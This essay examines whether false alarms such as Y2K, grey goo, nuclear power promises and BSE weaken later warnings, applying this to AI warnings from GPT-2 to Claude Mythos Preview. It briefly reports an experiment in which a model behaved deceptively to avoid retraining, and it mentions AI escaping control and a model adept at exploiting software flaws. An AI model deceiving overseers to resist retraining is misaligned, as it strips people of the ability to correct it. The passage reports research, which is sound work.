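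Repairs probably averted some of the harm. Large financial systems like the one at Anderson's bank would have gone wrong without them, and the telephone company Bell Atlantic, which spent close to $400 million, said its tests had found serious faults, according to Nextgov (1999). But the predicted collapse was a false alarm, and a great deal of the checking and replacement was probably unnecessary. Nobody knows how much the unnecessary work cost, because no government seems to have carried out a serious review. Australia's effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, and the official account of it ran to 17 pages.

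The Senate committee based its approval of the American effort on testimony from 1998 and early 1999, before the chip tests. Like the swine flu vaccination, the effort may have been reasonable when officials chose it, but it became harder to defend as spending continued after better evidence arrived.

### Why so few people objected

Quiggin attributes the excess to how organisations assign blame. A manager who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for the money saved but would be blamed if something broke. Repairing everything was safe, because if nothing went wrong the manager could say that the repairs had worked. The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in the United States. One IT manager told Computerworld that he had voiced doubts, "was promptly called on the carpet", and went back to writing contingency plans.

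If this was common, managers' agreement that full repairs were necessary was poor evidence that they were. The official reviews have a similar weakness, since most came from bodies set up to promote the repairs.

### What the public thought

By late 1999, most Americans did not expect a catastrophe. Gallup found that the share at least somewhat concerned about Y2K fell from 56% to 29% in the year to December 1999. Another Gallup poll found that the share expecting major problems fell from 34% to 12% between December 1998 and November 1999. *Rejection of crisis information*, a study of one southern state two months before the New Year, found people "relatively apathetic" despite more than a year of alarming coverage.

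Gallup (*Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*), CBS News (*Poll*) and YouGov (in a 2024 survey) each asked, in different words, whether the alarm had been justified.

| Poll | Favourable view | Unfavourable view |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | The warnings were necessary precautions: 59% | They were unnecessary overreactions: 38% |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | Time and effort spent on repairs explained the lack of problems: 63% | The problems were never serious: 32% |
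| YouGov, January 2024 | A serious problem, effectively managed: 14% | An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources: 68% |

CBS found that only 1% of Americans had noticed any problem, yet two days into the new year, people who credited the repairs outnumbered those who thought there had been nothing to repair by about two to one. This is surprising if one expects the preparedness paradox to take effect immediately. Slate's account, that people later decided Y2K had been a ruse, fits opinion in 2024 much better than opinion in January 2000.

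The polls are an imperfect measure of how opinion changed. YouGov's unfavourable answer combines exaggeration with waste, so it may have attracted people who thought the fault was real but the spending excessive. YouGov also questioned people aged 30 and over, some of whom were five years old in 1999. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a fall as large as that from 63% to 14%. Over time, the engineers who did the repairs had less reason to talk about them, while people still found the stories about falling aeroplanes funny.

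People may also remember the alarm as more widespread than it was. In the 2024 survey, 32% said they had been concerned at the time, but 72% remembered most other people being concerned. This matters for trust because people may now be blaming experts for more panic than there was.

People do not seem very angry about Y2K. In a YouGov poll, most respondents called it exaggerated and wasteful, but more approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled it. That would be odd if they thought officials had lied to them. The result suggests that people can judge a warning excessive without losing much respect for those who acted on it, though it does not show that they would believe the next warning.

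### Why the ozone warning kept its good name

The ozone layer is the usual example of a warning that people do recognise as a success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning drastically over Antarctica each spring, an effect nobody had predicted. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it, ending almost all CFC production. The worst of the predicted harm never came, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

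The most important difference between the ozone hole and Y2K is that ozone damage began before the remedy. People had seen maps of the hole, so they could not easily believe there had never been a problem. Y2K repairs had to be finished before the main failure was due.

Scientists also kept measuring CFCs and ozone after the treaty. CFC levels in the air have fallen slowly, and ozone has begun to recover roughly as the chemistry predicts. In 2018 researchers noticed that one of the gases was falling more slowly than expected, and others traced much of the excess to emissions from eastern China. Nobody took comparable measurements for Y2K, whose programmes closed within months. Officials could have gathered such data by leaving a sample of unimportant machines unrepaired and publishing what happened to them.

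Scientists also have a good estimate of what would have happened without the treaty limiting CFCs. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This estimate comes from a model, but scientists can test the chemistry behind it in other ways. The claim that civilisation would have failed without Y2K repairs rests mostly on the opinion of people who organised them. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if work had stopped two years earlier.

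Despite this good record, some people still question the ozone warning. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh asked his followers why people had panicked about the ozone hole for years and then stopped mentioning it. They stopped largely because the treaty was working.

### Y2K as an argument against other warnings

Commentators began using Y2K against other forecasts within about two weeks of the start of 2000. A newspaper column that Wood (2000) put online in mid-January invited readers worried by expert predictions to take comfort in remembering the millennium bug. Woudhuysen's column *Corrosive clairvoyants hinder progress*, from about 2002, mentioned Y2K in criticising forecasts about cyberterrorism. An Effective Altruism Forum essay on AI and crying wolf also discusses Y2K.

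Critics have most often compared Y2K with warnings about climate change. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that the IPA, an Australian think tank, began making this comparison on 15 January 2000 and that it became a staple of climate sceptics' rhetoric. He also noticed that most of these sceptics had gone along with the general alarm about computers before the rollover. If he is right, they already doubted climate scientists and used Y2K as a convenient example, rather than learning from it to doubt experts.

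Support for precaution on Y2K did not carry over to climate change. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, argue that the Y2K response applied the precautionary principle, and that it was championed by corporations and governments that routinely opposed precautionary policies on global warming. Companies repaired their own computers to protect their own business, and the job had an end date. People's reactions to a warning may therefore depend more on who would have to pay and who would suffer than on how the last warning turned out.

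None of this measures trust. Researchers could have tested whether Y2K lowered it by asking the same people, before and after the New Year, how much they believed experts on other subjects. They could still test it by reminding a random half of a group about Y2K and then showing everyone a warning about something else, such as AI. There seems to be no published study of either kind. Grantome lists a US government grant for surveys of the public during 1999, but they covered how people saw the risk of Y2K itself.

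The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, is the closest thing to a before-and-after measure of public trust. In the late 1990s, roughly four in ten Americans said they had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, and about the same share said so in the early 2000s. This makes a large general loss of trust unlikely. People could still have lost trust in computer experts, whom the question did not mention, or other events could have hidden a small general loss.

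Officials may have lost some credibility by reassuring the public. Umpleby, who studied Y2K as it happened, thought their reassurances became less believable once they were also trying to prevent panic. Listeners could no longer tell whether an official was calm because the systems were ready or because he wanted to keep people calm.

Y2K would be a poor reason to dismiss climate change even if every dollar of the repairs had been wasted. Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, contrasts decades of climate research with the almost complete lack of peer-reviewed work on how serious the computer problem was. Y2K is a better reason to be careful about warnings that, like the one about chips, depend on experts' untested estimates.

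## When optimism about a technology fails, does caution about it fail too?

The Y2K engineers warned about existing computers, while many other warnings concern machines that someone has promised but not built. If the machine doesn't appear, people have to decide how to judge the warning.

A failed promise about a technology can change how people see a warning about it in three ways. The promise and the warning may share a premise, usually that the technology will soon be powerful, so evidence against that premise counts against both. The same person may have made both, so people who stop believing her promises also stop believing her warnings. Or the promise may have included an assurance that the technology was safe, and if that assurance fails, caution becomes more believable.

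### Nanotechnology and the shared premise

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines too small to see that would build products atom by atom, cure diseases and copy themselves. He also described how the copies might run out of control and reduce life on Earth to dust, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Both the cures and the disaster depended on assemblers.

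Drexler's book first charmed and later frightened Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls raising the dangers at a conference in 1989. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to writing software for the Internet. In 1999 a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy reread Drexler, was dismayed at how little he remembered of the long section on dangers, and decided that the dangers were greater than Drexler had thought.

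Joy's fear of molecular assemblers depended on how feasible he thought they were, which was reasonable. But he inferred too much from progress in molecular circuits. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but a molecule that works as a switch is a long way from a machine that can build other machines. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, and that counts against his warning about gray goo.

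His warning that terrorists might engineer a plague is almost unaffected, because that danger never depended on assemblers. His warning about intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030, is partly affected. He expected molecular circuits to keep computers improving for another thirty years. Those circuits never took over, but engineers kept improving computers by other means, so one of his reasons for expecting the robots failed without making them much less likely.

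The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time, so there was no need to fear gray goo. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. In their last exchange, in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complains that the fear of grey goo also damaged optimism about the technology. Other scientists had begun to use the word "nanotechnology" for their own work on very small particles and materials, and he thinks they denied that assemblers were possible at all because they wanted to avoid any connection with grey goo. This explanation is convenient for him, since the scientists may simply have thought he was wrong about the chemistry.

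By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. He and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory the size of a desktop printer would make things more efficiently than a swarm of self-copying machines, so nobody had a reason to build the swarm. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and said the chief danger was deliberate misuse of the technology, such as making weapons.

A warning deserves suspicion when its proponent keeps it but replaces the mechanism behind it. Drexler has a fairly good defence, because he gave an engineering reason for dropping grey goo and his 1986 book had already discussed deliberate misuse. But misuse still requires factories that build things atom by atom, which nobody has made, so doubts about the technology apply to it as much as they did to grey goo.

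### Did doubts about grey goo hide nearer risks?

When the grey goo story collapsed, people in Britain became, if anything, more careful about the ordinary nanoparticles that companies were already putting into products. The collapse might have made them careless if they had treated nanotechnology as a single subject.

According to Physics World, remarks by Prince Charles in 2003 led to banner headlines about self-replicating robots. That year the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Campaigners at Corporate Watch wrote in 2004 that Sainsbury had already declared that nanotechnology raised no special issues and wanted eminent scientists to confirm it.

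The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure. Anthony Seaton, a doctor in the working group, later recalled that the physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles. The medical questions were harder, so the group looked for comparable materials that had already harmed people. It compared carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, with asbestos, and rounder nanoparticles with the particles in polluted air.

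Campaigners noticed the change before the report came out. The ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) observed that governments in Europe and North America were openly discussing the risks of nanoscale materials, in sharp contrast to a year earlier. At about the same time, Drexler retreated in print from his warning about grey goo.

Seaton's recollections come from *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), for which the Responsible Nano Forum asked 28 people to look back on the report after five years. He said the government had set aside almost no new money for research on hazards, but a substantial research effort had started anyway, including work on whether some nanotubes behave like asbestos. Other contributors were less satisfied. Andrew Maynard, an American specialist in nanotechnology safety, pointed to 45 sites around the world where people were releasing loose nanoparticles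 to clean up soil and groundwater, although the report had advised against it until more was known.

The more distant risks did lose attention. The physicist Richard Jones thought that because research on toxicity began late, toxicity dominated public debate and crowded out discussion of the far-reaching changes that nanotechnology might eventually bring.

The warning about nanoparticles probably survived because it didn't depend on assemblers being possible and came from different people, such as doctors who had studied asbestos and air pollution. The false alarm may even have helped, though this is a guess about a single country. Seaton thinks a fight like the one over genetically modified food was brewing before the report, and without that threat the government might not have asked for a review.

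### Nuclear power and the shared speaker

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear electricity has never been nearly that cheap, and opponents of the industry have quoted him ever since. In 2003 the head of the industry's trade association said the phrase had plagued nuclear power from the early days.

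He also said that Strauss had been talking about fusion, in which case the promise would have been about a technology that has yet to arrive, not about existing reactors. Supporters of this reading note that Strauss championed a fusion programme that was still secret, so he could not have named it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the agency's historian, mostly favours the view that he meant fission. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and his staff had suggested topics from the ordinary reactor programme. A few days after the speech, reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called its prospects very long-range.

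Few people remember that Strauss tried to separate his own opinions from his agency's. He told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he was making his as a private person. Power companies rejected the phrase almost immediately, partly because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, and one company president called it a myth. A former commissioner later said that nobody had taken it very seriously. So the phrase may have created little distrust of the industry and instead been useful to people who already distrusted it.

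The broken promise about price gave people no reason to dismiss warnings about accidents. Reactors worked and contained dangerous material, and their cost had no bearing on whether they might leak. The people warning about accidents were also mostly outsiders who had never promised cheap power. By contrast, Strauss's agency both promoted nuclear power and vouched for its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Anyone who distrusted the agency because of its promises had reason to discount its reassurances too, and so to worry more. Distrust of a speaker can therefore increase or reduce caution, depending on whether the speaker has been reassuring people or warning them.

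The accidents were much stronger evidence about safety than the price of electricity was. A 1975 government study had estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By March 1979, when part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. On the study's estimate, the chance of at least one such accident by then was about 2.5%. If the true risk was ten times higher, the chance was about 22%, roughly nine times as high. The accident was therefore evidence against the study's estimate of how often cores melt, but it was consistent with the study's conclusion that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public, because very little radiation escaped.

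Public opinion moved against nuclear power after the accidents, but they were not the only reason. In the mid-1970s most Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, and by the mid-1980s most opposed it. Plants also became far more expensive during those years. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy just before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, and the same share favoured it a year later. Support fell to 44% in 2016, when there had been no new accident and oil was cheap.

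Japanese government surveys came closer to measuring trust in experts than questions about support for nuclear power do. The share of people who considered scientists trustworthy fell from around four-fifths before the 2011 disaster to about two-thirds afterwards. Some of that loss probably had nothing to do with reactors, because the tsunami killed many thousands of people and seismologists had underestimated the earthquake.

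### British beef and the broken assurance

British officials said for years that beef was safe before they had to admit that it had probably killed people. Vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a committee of scientists judged it most unlikely that the disease would affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter on camera.

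On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, most probably from exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that officials had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. It called their campaign to reassure the public a mistake, and found that people had felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

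Genetically modified (GM) food reached British shops at about the same time, and people often say that BSE turned the public against it. When researchers at Lancaster University held group discussions about GM food in the late 1990s, participants brought up BSE without prompting. A later European project held similar discussions in five countries and reported that people mentioned BSE as an example of how officials normally behave, rather than as the event that had destroyed their trust. They were angry that officials had denied any uncertainty.

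The timing doesn't fit well with the simple story that BSE turned people against GM food. Among people who gave a view in the European Commission's opinion surveys, about two-thirds of Britons supported GM food in late 1996, more than six months after the announcement about beef. A tomato purée labelled as genetically modified sold well that year. British support fell to just under half by 1999. Support also fell steeply in Greece, from about half to about a fifth, although Greece had not yet found any cases of BSE.

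BSE did not by itself turn Britons against GM food. More likely, when campaigners and newspapers attacked GM food in 1998 and 1999, people who heard officials say there was no evidence of harm remembered hearing the same about beef. Even so, distrust may have had less effect than this suggests. Poortinga and Pidgeon found in a 2005 paper that people's trust in regulators was better explained as a result of their general attitude to GM food than as its cause.

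A failed assurance probably does make people more cautious, as unforecast disasters did in the online experiment on climate forecasts. But that caution may not improve their judgement. The beef scandal was good evidence that British food regulators played down uncertainty, but it had little bearing on whether genetically modified soya was safe. The GM foods on sale have since shown no sign of being more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

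### Critics who reject hype and doom together

Some critics think that people who warn of disaster from a technology make the same mistake as people who promise wonders from it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims and makes them frightening. Doug Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow: Meta tells investors that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, and critics who call it a mind-control ray are repeating the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to warnings that AI could ruin us.

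Criti-hype is criticism that shares the premise of the hype it attacks, namely that the technology is powerful. If a critic's only evidence that a product is dangerously powerful is the company's boast, she should drop the criticism when the boast proves false. The concept helps identify where a warning gets its evidence, but it can't settle whether the warning is true, since companies' boasts are sometimes accurate. It also doesn't fit everyone who fears AI. I.J. Good wrote about machines that improve themselves in the 1960s, long before any AI company had a product to sell.

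Vinsel also complains that fashionable worries take up the time of people who should be studying present harms. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarises his 2024 essay, says he criticises academics who publicly denounce technology's harms but choose to research hyped inventions that few people use yet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that companies oversell AI, makes a similar charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks people who warned of imminent AGI gave those companies free publicity and drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

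The British nanotechnology case is some evidence against a general rule of this kind, since alarm about grey goo came just before a rise in attention to nanoparticles. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported similar evidence on AI in 2025, from an experiment that showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiment measured worry, not research money or ministers' time, which are limited in a way that worry is not.

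Despite his scepticism about the technology, Marcus thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or twenty years would not be long. His scepticism has held up less well. In 2025 he saw no evidence that AI systems could compete with scientists except in menial work such as completing lines of code, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

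*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the most influential attempt to reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts of AI. Its argument allows for AI to be powerful, since it compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it calls normal technologies even though they changed a great deal. It objects to the picture of AI in both kinds of forecast as a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate stages, and the last is slow because organisations have to change how they work. On this view, a startling laboratory result may take decades to transform the economy, and people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

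Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want resilience to be "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), meaning that society should get better at absorbing shocks whatever their source. They also argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, if governments let only a few approved companies build powerful AI, those companies would become very powerful themselves. In effect, they are arguing that C, the cost of precautions in the rule about when to heed a warning, is much larger than the people giving the warning assume.

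*AI as Normal Technology* is a forecast too, and *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, says that some of its predictions have already failed. The reply accepts that AI may change the job market slowly, but treats the danger from AI as a separate question. That seems right, because a system that few firms have adopted could still do great harm if somebody used it to attack a power grid, or if its makers lost control of it.

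### Does a warning need a date?

People who warn about a technology often reply to critics that their warning is conditional. They say that machines of a certain kind would be dangerous if built, and that this can be true whether the machines arrive in five years or fifty.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a dangerous kind of machine will exist within twenty years, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance of disaster within twenty years is then 6%. If several promised dates pass without the machine appearing and she lowers the 60% to 20%, the overall chance falls to 2%, but she has learned nothing that would change the 10%. Someone who dismisses the danger along with the timetable, as some commentators did when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, has treated evidence about how soon the machine will exist as evidence about how dangerous it would be.

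One limit of the reply is that the two numbers may come from the same reasoning. Joy got his predicted dates and the dangers he warned about partly from Drexler's account of what assemblers could do, so a chemist who found a basic error in that account would have had to lower both numbers.

A late arrival may also be safer, since people would have more time to prepare, but a technology that arrives late can still advance quickly. AI researchers missed their predicted dates for half a century, and then progress became very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on slow adoption, and missed dates are poor evidence for that.

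The most practical objection is that even if the danger is real, precautions taken too early may be the wrong ones. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, finds this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* and adds that it does not apply to laws against harms AI is already causing. In nanotechnology, for example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, published guidelines around 2000 that were largely about preventing machines from copying themselves in the open environment. By 2004 Drexler thought nobody would have a reason to build such machines, and the working group in London was concerned about dust in factories.

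A conditional warning about a distant technology justifies research, or building things that would help in many kinds of emergency, better than it justifies detailed rules for a machine nobody can yet describe. The case for specific rules gets stronger as the technology comes closer or starts to exist.

### When a failed promise should matter

The table gives the conditions under which each route seems to hold. These conditions are inferred from a few well-known cases, which may not be typical, and no experiment has tested them.

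| What links the promise to the warning | It matters most when | It matters little when |
|---|---|---|
| A shared premise | The harm needs the same future machine as the benefit, and the failure suggests that the machine is impossible or very distant | The harm comes from something that already exists, or the failure concerned only price or popularity |
| A shared speaker | Most people know the danger only through the person or institution that made the promise | Independent people with evidence of their own give the same warning |
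| A broken assurance of safety | Officials denied uncertainty, people were hurt, and the same officials vouch for the next product | The promise was only about cost or convenience |

AI companies promise enormous benefits and assure customers that their current products are safe, while some of their leaders warn of catastrophe. A disappointing product could make those warnings less credible, while a serious accident would make them more credible and weaken the assurances of safety.

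## Have missed dates and early alarms weakened warnings about advanced AI?

Since 2019, AI companies have warned about their own products and critics have accused them of exaggerating. Almost anyone who says that advanced AI could be catastrophic is now accused of crying wolf. But few of the warnings were specific enough to have proved false, and people do not seem to have stopped believing them. Polls suggest that Americans are at least as worried about AI as they were in 2023.

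### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage a user typed. It released a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI said it was worried that people might use the program to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

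The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines about GPT-2, though people now remember it as OpenAI's own words. OpenAI's announcement described the delayed release as an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong decision, and did not mention human extinction.

OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after the feared harms had not appeared. By then other people had built similar programs. Chip Huyen, an engineer who worked at Nvidia at the time, thought the delay had achieved little because the work was easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

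OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was an unusually clear false alarm. OpenAI released the full model after nine months and nothing much happened, so the delay can't explain the lack of harm afterward. Y2K is harder to judge because nobody could see what would have happened without the repairs. The fear about GPT-2 was premature but not unreasonable, since machine-written spam and fake news sites did become common some years later, when the models were much better. But the warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself.

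The mistaken warning about spam from GPT-2 is very weak evidence of whether a far more capable machine could escape human control, though critics often cite it as a reason to dismiss warnings of catastrophe. The mistake is better evidence that AI companies overrate their newest models, which is a good reason to ask for proof the next time one of them says a model is dangerous.

### Two warnings without dates

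In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

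Neither document gave a date or a probability, so neither has missed a date. But the laboratories trained more powerful systems instead of pausing, and no catastrophe followed. This is a fairer test of the warnings than Y2K was, because hardly anyone took the recommended precaution. The result counts heavily against any signatory who was confident that the next generation of models would be disastrous, but very little against one who thought there was a small chance of disaster.

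A warning that gives no date can be misread, because people tend to supply one. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, cites coverage of the May 2023 statement as an example of the industry saying that unimaginable risks were imminent. The statement did not say when the risk would arrive, but "global priority" sounds urgent, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean "soon".

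### Looking for the false alarms

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, said at one of the newspaper's conferences in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". This is a claim about how audiences react, so it could be true even if no advocate had ever made a false prediction.

A writer who was worried about AI, and who thought the accusation of crying wolf was weak, looked for the false predictions behind it. None of the accusers the writer had read cited one. The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of AI catastrophe that had since failed, and received none that fit. Critics often accuse Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of crying wolf. He said in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, and nobody can call that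 forecast wrong before 2043.

The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers already agreed about the danger. Some forecasters had also avoided giving dates that could be proved wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has repeatedly refused to say when it will arrive. The writer described this as either to his credit or an enormous cop-out.

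The replies did include examples of other kinds of mistake. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed outside audits and other strict duties for models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and suggested that such models might threaten human survival if their goals were badly wrong. Meta had already given away a model above the lower limit. According to one reply, the protest group StopAI had demanded that every model above 10^23 operations be deleted, and later removed the demand from its website.

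The writer conceded that such low limits had fed the impression of crying wolf, but argued that a proposed rule is not a prediction. This is partly right, since someone who wants audits above a certain model size need only believe that disaster is possible there. But choosing that size still involves a judgement about where the danger starts, and hundreds of harmless models above the limit are evidence that it was set too low. Anyone who proposed such a limit should acknowledge this when proposing another.

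Others complained about exaggeration on social media. One researcher had published an experiment in which his team set up a situation where a model behaved deceptively to avoid retraining. He objected that a popular account's post made it sound as if the team had caught the model trying to escape in the wild. Another reader thought the post was a fair summary. Posts like this probably do more than any formal forecast to shape what people think AI researchers have predicted, though nobody seems to have measured it.

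The writer also said that the AI safety community will have cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most. If an advocate gave such AI a 60% chance of arriving in that time and a sceptic gave it 10%, ten years without it would favour the sceptic by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one. If the advocate had said 90%, the ratio would be nine to one. Either result would be a good reason to distrust the advocate's next timetable, but neither would show that such AI would be safe once built.

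### GPT-5 and the White House

Some officials declared the matter settled in August 2025, without waiting ten years. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a PhD-level expert in every subject and said it made him feel useless. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, reports that GPT-5 set records on standard tests but had technical bugs, and that many users felt it was a step backward. OpenAI also abruptly withdrew its older models and then restored them.

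David Sacks, the investor who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for *MIT Technology Review* that December. Most said they expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year earlier, and all remained committed to the cause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible within even thirty years, many people should be working on the problem. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was thankful for the extra time. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", called the two officials'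 posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

Russell is right about the logic, and his point holds for his own position but not for everyone on his side. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an *Atlantic* article from the same August, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". It also reports the view of Nate Soares, who leads the institute that Yudkowsky founded, that time has run out to put adequate safeguards in place. People who talk like this make imminence part of their case, and critics are entitled to hold them to it. But Tegmark's two years end in August 2027, so Krishnan's verdict on imminent danger came about two years too early.

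GPT-5's badly managed launch was weak evidence about the pace of the whole field, which moved quickly in 2026, most visibly in mathematics. Early that year, a writer in The Argument, an American magazine, reviewed the previous year's predictions about AI and was struck by how badly people had done when they let their feelings about the technology guide them. Officials who wanted faster development had a motive to find GPT-5's failings persuasive.

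The Trump administration's AI policy did not depend on GPT-5 either. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump had signed an order removing barriers to AI development in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 launched. In December, after Congress had declined to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he tried to block state regulation by executive order. Disappointment with GPT-5 gave the administration a new argument for what it already wanted, much as Y2K gave climate sceptics a new argument.

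### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Anthropic withheld the model because it was extremely good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws, and more than 40 others would also have access. The Decoder compares the two cases.

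| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Breaking into computer systems |
| Evidence for the danger | Samples of convincing text | Thousands of serious flaws in real software |
| What outsiders could check | How good the text was, but not how much harm it would do | Individual flaws, once the software's maintainers knew of them |
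| Who got access first | The public got smaller versions | Selected organisations got the full model |

One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, on a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without finding the problem. Anthropic also tested how often its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

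These figures come from the company selling the model. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified this time. People with nothing to gain from Anthropic's publicity had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been laughably bad until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Both men were describing the trend that Anthropic was warning about, though not Mythos Preview.

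Huyen's old objection still partly holds, because withholding one model does little if rivals can match it. Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. But Anthropic planned to refine its safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model before making models like Mythos Preview broadly available. Its partners could repair flaws in the meantime, so even a lead of a few months is valuable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6.

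The GPT-2 episode does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's credibility much with the audience that mattered most, large companies and open-source maintainers. They took the second warning seriously because they could see the flaws for themselves. Most people cannot judge a flaw in an operating system, so the company's reputation and the memory of 2019 may have mattered more to them.

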